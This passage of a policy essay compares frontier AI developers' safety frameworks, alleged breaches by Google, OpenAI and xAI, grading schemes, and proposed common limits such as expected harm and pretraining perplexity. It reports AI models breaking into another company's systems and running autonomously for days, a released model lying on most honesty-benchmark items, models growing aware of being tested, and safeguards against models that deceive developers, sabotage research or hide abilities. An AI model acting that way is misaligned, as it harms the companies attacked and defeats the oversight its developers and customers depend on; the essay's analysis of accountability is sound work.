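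Google DeepMind's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" without identifying it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, points out that the framework leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens if internal teams disagree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the separate trust must also approve. The officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means.

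Insiders at all three companies decide whether a model is safe enough, and their titles may not matter much to the hospital chain. But naming the decision-maker gives outsiders something to check. If Anthropic relied on a comparison with its rivals without board approval, an employee or auditor could report a clear breach. It would be harder to accuse Google DeepMind of letting the wrong people approve a release.

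The companies also differ in how much evidence they promise to publish. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and disclosing where it has removed information. If a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and the removed information would prevent readers from judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see the report and publish an assessment. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and may consider sharing it with others.

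Customers can't tell in advance from these frameworks which result would count as a failure. OpenAI sets performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it leaves them out of its tier descriptions and makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to detect when a model is getting close to a dangerous level, but it doesn't publish those numbers in its framework either. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private internal tests, which makes the results hard for outsiders to verify.

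### What one test could cover

Better vocabulary would remove some of the differences. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", but its critical level for cyberattacks is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. A customer told that both companies had a model at a critical level could easily think the two models were equally dangerous. Microsoft uses the word differently again. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, a model is at the Critical level if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI classifies similar help as High.

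Other differences matter even less. Google DeepMind's safety case and the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends are both explanations of why the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI would probably give similar results, because the AI tools of 2021 weren't much help to someone trying to make a weapon. An outsider could translate between these terms without changing what any of the companies had promised.

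With some care, the risk officer could therefore commission one study of how much each company's model helps beginners with laboratory work, and all three companies would have to take the results seriously under their own frameworks. She could also commission tests of how well the models attack defended computer systems. Those results would be directly relevant to OpenAI's thresholds and would give Google DeepMind part of what it needs to estimate harm, but they wouldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed a line in its policy. For automated AI research, she would need records from inside each company, and the thresholds would still differ, because one company's framework requires a doubling of progress and another's requires roughly a fivefold increase.

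A promise to stop training differs in substance from a promise to add safeguards before release, so rewording them in shared terms would not make them equivalent. The exceptions for rivals also mean that a developer might have to withhold a model in March but could release the same model in April, after a competitor had released a more dangerous one. Examining the model alone would therefore not show whether the developer had broken its pledge.

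Anthropic bases its policy on arguments for safety rather than fixed lists of controls, and it acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Anthropic would then no longer have the final say on its own models.

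## Whether observers agree when a breach is alleged

Critics accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments in 2025 and OpenAI of breaking its own framework in 2026. No outsider had the final say in either case, so legislators, journalists, campaigners and officials had to decide for themselves whether each company had kept its word.

### Google's "experimental" release

The accusation against Google was based on the Seoul promises to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to tell the public how the company was carrying out the commitments, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part. Under the same text, signatories should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

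On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, under the label "experimental", and published nothing about its safety tests. TIME reported that 22 days later Google published a model card, the document in which it usually describes such tests, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found that the model had improved significantly, but not yet dangerously, in areas such as hacking. The update mentioned outside testers without naming them.

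Journalists noticed the gap first. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had evaluated the model. The main accusation came on 29 August in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive by the campaign group PauseAI UK and signed by 63 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. The signatories argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its label. PauseAI's longer statement of the case, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, says Google violated the spirit of the promise to assess risks and explicitly violated the promise to explain outsiders' involvement.

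Google gave two answers, almost five months apart. In April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left its experimental stage. In August a spokesperson said Google was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the release, and named three other outside testers.

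The charges differ considerably in strength. Google said it had tested the model before release, and the signatories offered no evidence that it hadn't. Critics could fairly complain that government testers got the model late, but the Seoul text lets each company decide when outside evaluations are appropriate. It also sets no deadline for a company to publish its results. In the letter, the signatories asked Google for a publication timeline, which they probably wouldn't have needed to do if the commitments contained one.

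The charge about outsiders' involvement is stronger. The eighth promise is to explain such things, and from April to August Google wouldn't say whether a government had tested the model. Google could have replied that the clause doesn't say whether a company must explain this for every model or only describe its general practice. Still, it is hard to say that Google explained outsiders' involvement when it avoided a direct question about it for months.

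Google's claim that the model was "experimental" was probably its weakest argument. A few days before Doshi made it, Google had released the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. If a company can call a release on that scale an experiment, it can put off any duty that begins at deployment for as long as it likes.

The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about the rule, particularly what counts as deployment and when a report is due. Until Google gave its account in August, it was also unclear when the institute had received the model. People who accepted that account still had to decide whether the commitments allowed testing after release, so the dispute continued.

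The British government was well placed to settle the matter because it had co-hosted the summit where the companies signed. In July a member of Parliament asked what assessment it had made of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and she welcomed a framework Google had recently published. In her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she didn't say whether Google had complied.

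Other developers had done similar things without receiving such a letter. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI had published none for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that other apparent violations also worried the group, but that it had focused on Google because Google DeepMind was nearby. That was a sensible choice for a small British campaign, but Google's rivals couldn't tell from it whether a three-week delay was too long for every developer or only for one based near the group.

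PauseAI volunteers responded by emailing their representatives, and legislators signed the letter. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office was its largest up to that point. Neither Nolan nor TIME reports that any customer left.

Google may have changed its practice afterwards. In a question to the government in January 2026, a parliamentarian assumed that the company had given the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and asked whether four other developers had done the same. In the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister declined to say which models the institute had tested, citing commercial and security sensitivities. So even if Google did respond to the criticism, customers have to rely on the company's own account, because the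 government doesn't routinely confirm which developers have given its testers access.

### OpenAI and a model that might be autonomous

The Seoul text left so much open that people could be expected to disagree about it. OpenAI's case is a better test of the own-framework standard, because OpenAI wrote the clause in question and California law requires the company to follow it. The clause requires safeguards against a misaligned model before OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. A misaligned model here means one that might deceive its developers, sabotage their research or hide its abilities.

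OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it was treating a release as High in cybersecurity for the first time, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring didn't prevent harm well enough for the kind of report its framework expects on internal risks.

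The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and thereby violated Senate Bill 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, who called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company may adopt any plan it likes and change it when needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

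OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber ability alone triggers the safeguards. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for extended periods. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

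Several outsiders rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, so this is the accuser's account. All these critics work on or write about AI safety, so their agreement doesn't show how a bank or a hospital would have read the clause.

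Someone who read the framework before the dispute began is a better guide to its meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, listed safeguards against misalignment among those that High cyber ability would trigger, but qualified this with "probably". The critics' reading thus seems more natural, though a careful reader with no release to attack or defend already had some doubt.

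If the critics are right about the rule, OpenAI's own description of its monitoring provides most of the evidence for a breach, and they would mainly have to show that its internal use of the model was large in scale. Under OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and nobody had a good way to find out. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its experts' judgment.

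Some evidence supported the other side. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card itself reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence makes a confident denial harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that the model could have carried out a long plan against its developer's wishes, which is the danger OpenAI had in mind.

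OpenAI also treated two kinds of uncertainty differently in the same system card. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it couldn't measure well either. The framework as OpenAI explained it doesn't settle whether OpenAI needed to show that the safeguards were unnecessary or its critics needed to show that they were required, so a customer who believed every fact in the system card would still have to decide.

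Suppose 60 per cent of customers accept the critics' reading and see a breach. If three in ten of the others think the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards anyway, a total of 72 per cent see a breach. In the earlier example, where ten customers could each leave separately and the seller gained 30 by cheating, the seller would then lose 28.8 on average, so cheating would still be slightly profitable even though most customers saw a breach.

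A developer that judges its own models may also favour the conclusion that suits it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His remark gives customers a reason to want someone other than the developer to assess autonomy, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI judged its own models unreasonably.

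The timing also counts against OpenAI, which explained its clause in the document that accompanied the model. When readers asked Anthropic what its threshold for automated research meant, the company could clarify it without defending a particular release. As the Midas Project argued, a company that finds its rules unclear can clarify them before it releases a model. Even a reader who believed that OpenAI had always meant the narrower rule might object to the timing.

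California's Attorney General could give an official reading of the framework, though perhaps only by taking OpenAI to court. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

Gallagher describes two further cases in which the developer's wording looked firmer. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

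Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had carried out extra evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along.

This dispute was mainly about the facts, since few could deny that the score had risen materially. Outsiders couldn't see which model they were using or what Google had tested. The rule was also in dispute, though less so, because the passage Gallagher quotes commits Google to evaluate an updated model, whereas the Midas Project had asked about publication. If Google did run the extra tests before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but no one outside the company could tell.

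xAI had done what critics of vague frameworks often ask for and given a number. Under its August 2025 framework, as Gallagher describes it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks dishonesty could be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only chats.

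Nobody disputed that the score of 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50. They disagreed about which models the limit covered. xAI could have prevented this by writing "every model we release", which would have made the score a clear breach, or "every general chatbot", which would have exempted the model. METR also observes that xAI describes its numerical thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which gives the company a second defence. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, which Gallagher describes as just below the limit.

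### When the harm comes first

In all these disputes, critics started from a promise and argued that the developer had fallen short of it. But when OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, people could see that something had gone wrong without reading a safety framework.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that some critics quickly tied the incident to OpenAI's promise to halt the development of a model that reaches its Critical level. Calvin said at least one of the models looked "awfully like" it met the cybersecurity criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought a plain reading would put the models over the threshold. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions on the point. Its spokesperson called the incident unprecedented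 and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers.

Johnston also acknowledged that it wasn't clear whether the flaws in the July incident were serious enough to meet the Critical threshold, which refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

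The critics agreed on which text applied but argued about whether the incident met it. Even if it clearly had, that wouldn't have proved a breach, because OpenAI had never promised that no model would escape from a test. As with Astra, critics would also have needed to know what OpenAI did with the models afterwards. The incident is strong evidence of what the models could do, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI kept its commitments.

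The July incident changed the February dispute. OpenAI had said that only models with long-range autonomy needed the safeguards against misalignment. The models involved in July reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. He no longer had to prove what the clause meant, because he could use OpenAI's reading of it and ask for the facts. A developer that defends itself with a narrow interpretation also tells its critics what evidence would count against it next time.

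On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the UK's minister for AI about the incident, but she didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a voluntary commitment. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied, whether developers were testing models robustly enough, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

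Parliament can pass a law without establishing that a company has broken a promise, and a customer may not need to establish a breach either. If a bank's risk officer hears that a supplier's models have attacked another company, she can drop the supplier to protect the bank. She can also expect other customers to have heard the news, because a visible harm creates common knowledge in a way that a disputed clause rarely does.

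But if customers punish only harm, punishment depends heavily on luck. Suppose Ostler and Pellew each save $30 million by skipping proper safeguards against a misaligned model, and each runs a 10 per cent risk of a public incident. If an incident would drive away all ten customers, worth $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the safeguards is still very profitable. It would remain profitable until the risk reached 60 per cent. If an evaluator reported the missing safeguards and customers treated that as a breach, each developer would lose the $50 million whether or not an incident occurred.

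Customers who punish only harm also can't tell the developer how to win them back. Harbord's merchants knew to stop shunning a cheat once he had paid what he owed. One customer who left OpenAI over the July incident might return after an apology, and another only after a technical report or a year without another incident. A broken promise at least suggests a remedy, which is for the developer to do what it promised.

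### What graders agree about

Graders have compared developers more systematically than campaigners or legislators have, using criteria they write down in advance. But the graders have mostly measured different things. If several of them reached similar judgments about the same developers, customers might use the results as a common standard.

Stelling and colleagues scored what twelve developers had promised in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks and governs its own decisions. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A developer that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent.

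The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, has an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six domains. Stelling and colleagues note that it covers many safety practices unrelated to frameworks. The 2025 grading of sixteen companies on their White House commitments assessed what each had done about eight promises from 2023. Stelling and colleagues also cite two proposed schemes that nobody had yet applied, one with seven criteria graded from A to F and another with nine broad criteria such as clarity and robustness.

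The best company in the White House grading scored 83.3 per cent, more than twice Anthropic's 34 per cent for its framework. These figures don't contradict each other, because a company can do most of what it promised in 2023 and still have a framework that would seem inadequate at a nuclear power station. Neither the gap between the scores nor a developer's place near the top of both lists shows whether the graders agreed about the industry.

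Rankings also depend on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose Ostler scores 60 per cent on governance and 10 per cent on risk analysis, while Pellew scores 20 and 40. If the two criteria count equally, Ostler leads by 35 to 30. If risk analysis counts double, Pellew leads by 33 to 27. Two graders could therefore agree on every fact and score and still disagree about which company is safer.

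Such reversals are quite possible with real developers because their strengths are uneven. A developer that matched the best mark on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent for governance, while the median is 20 per cent. If it did the same on risk analysis, it would score 39 per cent, while the median is 17 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, and the median developer scored zero. A grader who gave that post a lot of weight would put Anthropic further ahead than one who cared mainly about limits on risk, where every developer scored below 25 per cent.

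Graders could agree perfectly on a ranking and still not know who had broken a promise. Cohere came last because its framework contains little of what Stelling and colleagues looked for, but it may have kept every promise in it. Anthropic came first, although it had admitted in 2024 that it finished a round of tests three days late. A developer that promises more will usually earn a higher score and have more promises to break. A grader who rewards promised safeguards against misaligned models would give OpenAI credit for the clause that the Midas Project later accused it of breaking.

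Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, and they think current frameworks may be more useful to developers working out how to manage risk than to people trying to hold those developers to account.

The White House grading comes closer to finding breaches because it looked at what companies had done, but a percentage score doesn't settle whether a company broke its pledge. If Ostler scores 55 per cent on a promise to test its models, the hospital's buyer may say that it mostly kept the promise, while the bank's risk officer may say that it left nearly half the work undone. They would need to agree on a pass mark, which they could dispute as easily as the meaning of "adequate".

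Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. They published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, so that readers could check their judgments. This detail is more useful than a total alone, because two graders could both give a developer 18 per cent while scoring most of the individual criteria differently.

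Simple percentages can also overstate agreement about breaches. Suppose two graders examine the same 100 releases and each finds ten in breach, but only four releases are on both lists. The graders agree about 88 releases, but 84 of those are releases that neither found in breach. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is only about 0.33, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of Ostler's customers followed one grader and half followed the other, a boycott that needed both halves could punish only four of the 16 releases that at least one grader found in breach.

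## Whether a common, measurable limit can be written

The two graders would have disagreed about fewer releases if developers had promised to stay below a numerical limit that everyone measured the same way. In 2026 researchers and developers proposed several such limits. Ostler's customers could enforce one only if they could tell from outside that a developer had crossed it, and enforcing it would be worthwhile only if models beyond the limit were more dangerous.

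### Attempts, successes and damage

Anterola and colleagues tried to write a common floor, a minimum requirement that is measured the same way for every developer and that each may exceed. They argue that if one company's trigger for its safeguards is weak or impossible to verify, its rivals come under pressure to match it. With a floor, outsiders could start comparing and auditing the companies immediately, and if governments later created an oversight body, it could enforce the floor.

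For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they measure danger as expected harm. For each way of attacking, this is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm a model adds is the total with the model minus the total without it.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into company payment systems, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If Ostler's model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm rises to $30 million, so the model adds $10 million. If the model also makes attacks easier and criminals make 1,500 attempts as a result, the harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million in total.

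The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. The factor is lower if only vetted customers have access. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. With made-up factors of 0.2 and 3, the $10 million becomes $2 million for a vetted release and $30 million for published weights. A floor of $15 million would therefore permit the vetted release and the public interface, but not the published weights.

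Researchers can also break an attack into steps and multiply the chances of completing each one. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each of four steps succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60 per cent, the attacker's overall chance of success roughly doubles, to about 13 per cent. A test of only one step could miss most of this increase.

### Where the figures come from

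To check whether Ostler had crossed a $15 million floor, an outsider would need a figure for each part of the formula. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion the FBI recorded in 2024 as a lower bound because it covers only losses that people reported to the FBI.

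The researchers rely on tests in a simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps, to assess what models can do. Any evaluator can repeat these tests under the same conditions, but the results don't show how often criminals would succeed against real companies. The remaining figures, including the share of attacks that use each method and how much each kind of release matters, are the researchers' own estimates, which they offer as illustrations. They would like to replace these estimates with structured expert judgments, records of real incidents and audited measurements of safeguards.

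Errors in these figures multiply. If the number of attempts, the rise in the success rate and the harm per success could each be half or twice what Ostler assumed, the $10 million estimate could be anything from $1.25 million to $80 million. Ostler could defend a figure well below the floor, while the bank's risk officer could defend one well above it. Neither could show the hospital's buyer a breach as clear as a missed deadline, though they would know which numbers they disagreed about, and better records might bring their estimates closer.

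The evidence is weakest on how much a restricted release reduces harm. This is a particular problem for customers, because the developer probably knows the most about how well its own safeguards work.

Even a floor with reliable figures might not match the law. California's Senate Bill 53 covers risks of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up harm over a year. If a model caused 2,000 extra break-ins a year at $1 million each, it would add $2 billion in annual harm, but no single incident would come close to the legal figure.

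The method works best where companies already mean roughly the same thing, as with OpenAI's High cyber threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet write a common floor at OpenAI's Critical level, since the other two companies have no equivalent. OpenAI promises to halt development at that level, so a common floor would not yet help customers who want every developer to stop at the same point.

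Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. The formula shows why such a number is hard to set. Suppose someone attempts a catastrophic attack once every ten years, a success does $1 trillion of damage, and a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. The model then adds $1 billion a year in expected damage. If attempts happen once a century, it adds $100 million, and we could hardly tell from a few decades of records which rate was right. They regard their result as useful because it identifies the missing evidence. In the meantime, the risk officer has no common number for the danger that made her worry about Ostler's tests.

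### Noticing when AI progress speeds up

Anterola and colleagues don't use expected harm for automated AI research, because it could worsen many dangers at once instead of causing one particular kind of harm. They look for a sudden increase in the pace of AI progress, in three steps:

1. Choose a measure of AI progress.
2. Work out how fast it has normally improved.
3. Check whether a model has broken from that trend.

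They say the resulting floor already covers the language of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is more promising than their other two results, because Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up could be multiples of the same baseline. Developers would still have to agree on the measure and which multiple should trigger action.

The developers would also have to agree on what counts as normal progress. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 6 points in one year, 8 in the next and 12 in the third, and then by 20 after Ostler's researchers began using a new model. Progress would have more than doubled relative to the three-year average of about 9, but not relative to the third year's 12. If the developers agreed on the baseline in advance, their customers could apply the rule without knowing much about AI research.

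An annual rate of progress takes time to measure, though. By the time outsiders could be confident that progress had doubled, the model might have been helping to design its successors for months. Customers could punish the developer for this, but they might not see the trend early enough to prevent it.

### A limit on how well models predict

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measurement that developers can take much earlier. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on 22 November for common limits that would use perplexity along with other measurements.

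During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. Log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If it gave one correct token a probability of one-half and the next a probability of one-eighth, the average is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 4. This means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

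OpenAI measures it on parts of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* report the following values and abilities. The perplexities in the second column assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
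|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began answering open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | OpenAI expects further abilities but doesn't know which |

A perplexity limit could stop a developer before it had built a dangerous model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often find out what a model can do only after building it. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which makes tests of their behaviour harder to trust. A perplexity score from early in training might be less affected.

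But the values don't show where to set a limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. If the industry chose 0.70, it would be guessing that the next dangerous ability lies just beyond it. Some text is impossible to predict, so the score has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. A score of 0.70 would be close to the minimum if that were 0.65, but far from it if it were 0.3.

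Pachocki's limit also has two parts, a number and a condition for exceeding it. Developers would promise not to exceed the number until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down. Suppose Ostler publishes a new monitoring tool in March and trains past the limit in April. The hospital's buyer might call the tool a successor, while the risk officer might call it a small update. They would then disagree about whether Ostler had broken its pledge, even though they agreed on the score. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

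Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, so developers don't yet have a number to adopt. Some of them do publish their scores.

### Whose text and whose tokens

The most immediate objection is that different developers' scores aren't comparable. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and each company has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If Ostler's tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens, Ostler's score is 0.8. If Pellew's divides it into 200, Pellew's score is 1.0. Under a limit of 0.9, Ostler would be in breach and Pellew would not, although their models are equally good.

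Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reports that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the test set, which Suleyman calls a special case. He suggests that companies might otherwise report bits per byte, which divides the loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. By that measure, Ostler and Pellew in the example would both score about 0.29.

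Bits per byte wouldn't make the test fair. A developer that trains on code resembling OpenAI's would probably do better on OpenAI's test set than an equally good one that trains mainly on novels. The industry would need a shared set of texts that no developer had used in training, and someone to keep it secret. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make such a set fairly easily, and they expect other parts of the proposal to cause more trouble. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, supports slowing AI development.

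They consider a simple version under which developers don't train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Customers could check each developer's next model against its best existing one on the same text, without comparing companies. Every developer would follow the same rule, though their scores would differ. But if Ostler scored 0.76 and Pellew 0.82, the freeze would preserve Ostler's lead, and Pellew would have good reason to refuse.

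Even one company's scores may not be strictly comparable over time. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi worries that the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. That matters little when one model scores 0.99 and another 0.76, but it could affect whether a breach is found if the limit is 0.70 and two auditors measure 0.695 and 0.705.

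### What the score leaves out

Pachocki lists another weakness that better measurement can't fix, which is that developers can make a model much more capable after pretraining, for instance by teaching it to reason in steps, without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the limit had been set at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI might therefore have been able to build something close to GPT-5.2 while keeping its promise.

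Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could already turn their existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher by improving only the later stages of training. That AI could probably then build more capable systems despite the limit. If they are right, customers could see no change in any developer's score even as the danger grew.

The score can also exaggerate a change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's 13 published models for METR. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A developer whose best model scored 0.76 would have needed almost three years to reach 0.70 at the earlier pace, but would need about five months at the new one.

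Applying Anterola and colleagues' three steps to these figures would show a very clear break in the trend. But the earlier pace looks slow partly because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, so overall progress probably didn't speed up sevenfold. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

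People would also have to agree on what caused an acceleration. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling plausibly due to automation. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Outsiders can see the acceleration but not how much of the work OpenAI's models did.

### Anthropic publishes its own curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. He regards loss as an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more doubtful about basing a limit on it, and thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for its drawbacks. He stresses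 that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

Anthropic's loss curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan published scores for the models' overall capabilities alongside the losses. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

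This information is useful to customers whatever they think of perplexity. Many promises in safety frameworks concern models that developers use internally, and customers can't ask whether a developer kept those promises if they don't know the models exist. They could have learned about the August model four months earlier if Anthropic had published its scores as it went along.

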